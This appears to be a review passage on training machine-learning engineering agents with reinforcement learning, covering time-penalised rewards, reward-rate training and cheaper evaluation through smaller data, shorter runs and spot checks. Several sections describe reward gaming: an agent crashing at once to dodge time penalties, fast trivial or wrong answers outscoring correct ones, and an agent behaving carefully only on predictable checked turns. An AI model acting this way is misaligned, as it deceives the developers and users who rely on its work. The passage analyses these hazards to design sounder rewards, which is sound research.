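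Running times still fell during training with the correction. Yang and colleagues explain that high-scoring programs tend to be fast. This explanation is plausible, but it weakens the case that the original collapse was mainly a distortion. If the plotted example is the pizza task, as the linear model suggests, two uncorrected runs scored 0.62 and 0.64, so part of the 0.05 gap could be ordinary variation between runs.

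The comparison also can't show why the correction helped. It may have removed a bias or added a preference for slow programs that happened to suit these tasks. Repeating the test with a trainer that waits for every program would separate the two explanations, because there would be no bias to remove. A simpler check would be to count how many slow programs the trainer started and how many it used, but the paper doesn't report these counts.

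### Putting a price on time

Sometimes a developer wants the agent to prefer fast programs. Tian and Yang (2026), in *Reward-Rate Policy Gradient for Efficient Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, train an agent to earn as much reward as possible per second. Their method subtracts a charge for running time from each program's reward:

r̃ = r − ρ̂ × δ

Here r is the program's score, δ is its running time in seconds, and ρ̂ estimates how much reward the agent could earn per second by using its time well. Duration weighting leaves the reward unchanged and is meant to give slow programs a fair chance of earning it, whereas reward-rate training deliberately penalizes slow programs, even when the trainer collects every result.

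On the pizza task, the 115-second random forest scores 0.02 more than logistic regression and takes about 114 seconds longer. It is the better program unless the reward deducts more than about 0.00018 points per second of running time, or 0.63 points per hour.

Finding the right price is circular because the price depends on the best use of the time, which the agent hasn't learned yet. One solution is to start with a price of zero, choose the best program at that price, and use that program's reward per second as the next price. The table applies this procedure to four actions from Tian and Yang's simulations. The last four columns give each action's reward after the charge, with the best in bold.

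| Reward | Seconds | Price 0 | Price 0.3 | Price 0.475 | Price 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 3.0 | **0.90** | 0.00 | −0.53 | −0.60 |
| 0.57 | 1.2 | 0.57 | **0.21** | 0.00 | −0.03 |
| 0.50 | 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.20 | **0.03** | **0.00** |
| 0.21 | 0.6 | 0.21 | 0.03 | −0.08 | −0.09 |

At a price of zero, the procedure picks the action with the highest reward. That action earns 0.90 in 3 seconds, so the next price is 0.3. The price then rises to 0.475 and finally to 0.5, where the procedure picks the same action as in the previous round and stops. This action has only the third-highest reward but earns the most per second. Tian and Yang prove that this kind of procedure reaches the best rate in a finite number of rounds if each rate is exact, and ends up in a range around the best rate if the estimates are slightly wrong.

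With a language model, they can only estimate the rate, so they fit a statistical model to the rewards and running times of past programs, draw 1,000 plausible rates from it, and use the 95th percentile as the price.

Failed programs need to be scored separately. Suppose a program loses 0.01 points for each second it runs. A working program that scores 0.6 in 100 seconds ends up with −0.4, while one that crashes immediately gets almost 0. The agent could then do best by crashing on the first line. To prevent this, Tian and Yang give every failed program a penalty of −10 and deduct points as if it had run for the full time limit. With a limit of 600 seconds, the crash in this example gets −16.

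### What the reward-rate experiments found

Tian and Yang trained Qwen3.5-4B, a four-billion-parameter model, on 22 Kaggle competitions with a penalty for time, and trained a baseline the same way without the penalty. Both agents repeatedly improved their earlier programs, and the researchers compared their average scores after the same total running time. The agent trained with the penalty did 19.2% better on average, leaving out the competitions with the largest and smallest improvements.

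This comparison suits a method that aims for reward per second, but it doesn't show which agent would write the better program if time didn't matter. The paper's main example, identifying which of three authors wrote a passage of horror fiction, doesn't show a trade-off between speed and quality. The baseline's program trained 1,200 decision trees in 13 seconds and had an error of 0.727, while the other agent's program used logistic regression, took 5 seconds and had an error of 0.469. The faster program used the same kind of model that Yang and colleagues had treated as a symptom of distorted training.

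The second experiment was a race to train a small language model on eight GPUs until its loss fell to 3.28. Tian and Yang report an 85.7% advantage over the baseline, which appears to mean that the loss fell 85.7% further below the target, not that the loss was 85.7% lower. They ran the experiment only twice, for ten updates each time. The baseline's reward already included a fixed time penalty, which counted 20 seconds as equal to 0.001 of loss, and the two rewards also differed in other ways. The result is therefore weak evidence that estimating the penalty works better than fixing it.

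### When a fast wrong answer pays better

Reward per second depends on where the scoring scale starts. On the pizza task, a program that makes the same prediction for every request has an AUC of 0.5. If it runs in a tenth of a second, it gets 5 points per second, compared with 0.64 for a logistic regression that takes one second. Subtracting 0.5 from every score would remove this advantage. The same subtraction would have no effect in GRPO without a time penalty.

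Tian and Yang used the competition's own score in 15 tasks and the program's leaderboard percentile in the other seven. The percentile is safer because it usually gives a trivial prediction almost no reward. They also counted any running time below 0.1 seconds as 0.1 seconds, so that no program's rate could grow without limit.

Scientific analysis has a more serious version of this problem. Suppose a correct analysis takes 600 seconds and earns 1 point, a wrong one takes one second and earns 0, and each second of running time deducts 0.01 points. The correct analysis then scores −5 and the wrong one −0.01. The penalty for failures wouldn't help, because the wrong analysis runs and produces a valid answer. It makes sense for an agent to skip slow questions when it can collect points elsewhere, but a scientist still needs this question answered.

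A developer could avoid this by penalizing run time only among correct analyses. The penalty would then favor the faster of two sound methods without making a wrong answer the better choice. This requires a check for correctness, so analyses with silent errors that the check misses would still be treated as correct.

### What a long run costs

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) write in *Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents* that unit tests can check a software change quickly, but checking a machine-learning program means preparing the data, training a model and measuring its performance. They argue that doing this at every step makes reinforcement learning on fresh attempts prohibitively slow. They say other researchers have resorted to imitation or to substitute rewards computed in advance, which gives the agent less opportunity to explore.

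Training on fresh attempts is possible for small tasks. Yang and colleagues trained a model with only three billion parameters, using three runs for each of 12 competitions. Each run took one to three days on eight GPUs, so their main results would have taken roughly 7,000 to 21,000 GPU-hours.

Time limits and memory largely determine how long each update takes. Tian and Yang's agent writes 128 programs per update, and each may use two processor cores and 16 gigabytes of memory. Running them all at once would need 256 cores and about two terabytes of memory, so the researchers run 16 at a time. At that rate, an update would take 80 minutes if every program reached the usual limit of 600 seconds, and 40 seconds if every program took 5 seconds.

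The average run time can also rise as the agent improves. Suppose a working program takes a minute and one that crashes takes a second. The average is under 3 seconds when 3% of programs work, but 54 seconds when 90% do. A budget based on the first few updates could be too small by a factor of almost 20.

Checking an agent's work can cost more than doing it. In the harder competitions that Naik and colleagues tested, the reviewer in AdaPRA accounted for 75% of the total cost. Using the same reviewer to produce a training reward would require a review of every rollout in a group.

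### Smaller datasets

The most direct way to save time is to give the agent less data, but this can change which program is best. Simple models often do well on small datasets, and complex ones need more data to outperform them. If logistic regression beats a neural network on 1,000 rows but loses to it on a million, a reward computed on 1,000 rows trains the agent to choose the wrong method for the full dataset.

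The reward can reveal that too much data was removed if the agent removed it, but not if the trainer did. Tian and Yang prompt the agent to save time by training on only some of the rows or features, but the reward still comes from the competition's own test, so the agent's score falls if it discards too much. When the trainer shrinks the whole task, the reward measures success only on the smaller task.

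Shrinking the test data makes the reward noisier. For a classifier that is right 80% of the time, accuracy measured on 100 examples has a standard error of 4 percentage points, compared with 0.4 on 10,000. GRPO could then reinforce programs that scored higher by chance. Testing every program in a group on the same examples cancels some of this noise. Making predictions usually takes much less time than training a model, so it is often better to cut the training data and keep the full test set.

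A smaller dataset can also hide a silent error. In the gene example, cutting the dataset from 20,000 genes to ten would lower the average number of false discoveries from about 1,000 to 0.5. If the genes vary independently, the uncorrected analysis produces no false discoveries in about 60% of datasets, so it reaches the right answer and receives full reward. Cutting the number of genes would save time by removing the many tests that make the correction necessary. It would be safer to keep all the genes, use fewer samples, and calculate a new reference answer.

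### Shorter runs

The program that scores best within a time limit may not be the one that would score best with more time. Some methods improve quickly and then stop, while others start slowly and end up ahead. Stopping early favors the quick starters, even if the trainer collects every result and doesn't penalize running time.

A strict time limit can also remove the reward altogether. Tian and Yang doubled the limit from 600 to 1,200 seconds in four of their 22 competitions because almost no honest attempt could finish in time. Under the shorter limit, all attempts in a group would often have failed, and the rewards would have done little to distinguish a slow but sound program from a broken one.

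The language-model race handles the time limit better. If a program is still training after 1,500 seconds, the system stops it but keeps the last valid measurement of its loss, so a slow program gets credit for the progress it made. This works when a program reports a meaningful score as it runs. Most statistical analyses don't, so a correct analysis stopped halfway may have no answer to score.

### Less frequent checks

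Checking less often doesn't change the task but gives less information about it. Naik and colleagues tried several review schedules on the 38 easier competitions, with one attempt at each.

| How often the reviewer checked | Average leaderboard percentile |
|---|---|
| Never | 48.4 |
| Every 20 turns | 49.9 |
| Every 10 turns | 56.4 |
| Every 5 turns | 52.7 |

Checking every 10 turns added 8 points, while checking every 20 added 1.5. Checking every 5 turns did worse than every 10, perhaps because the reviewer interrupted the agent too often, but with single attempts, the difference could also be due to chance. On the harder competitions, the researchers checked every 20 turns to limit the cost. If the reviewer's cost is proportional to the number of reviews, checking every 10 turns would have raised the total cost by 75%, and checking every 40 would have cut it by about 38%.

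In training, the effect depends on how the trainer treats steps it doesn't check. Suppose it checks a random 10% of steps and gives the rest full marks. The average penalty for a bad step is then only a tenth of the usual one, so the agent might gain by taking shortcuts. Multiplying the penalty by ten restores the average but makes individual rewards more erratic. The choice of steps must also be unpredictable, because an agent that is checked on every twentieth turn could learn to be careful only on those turns.

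Developers can test a reward based on short runs by also running some programs in full and comparing the rankings within each group. As with spot checks of a learned judge, they have to keep making this comparison during training, because the agent may start writing programs for which short runs are misleading. The full runs use up part of the time saved. If a full run takes an hour and a short one takes two minutes, adding one full run for every 30 short ones doubles the total running time, but the total is still only a fifteenth of what it would be with full runs alone.
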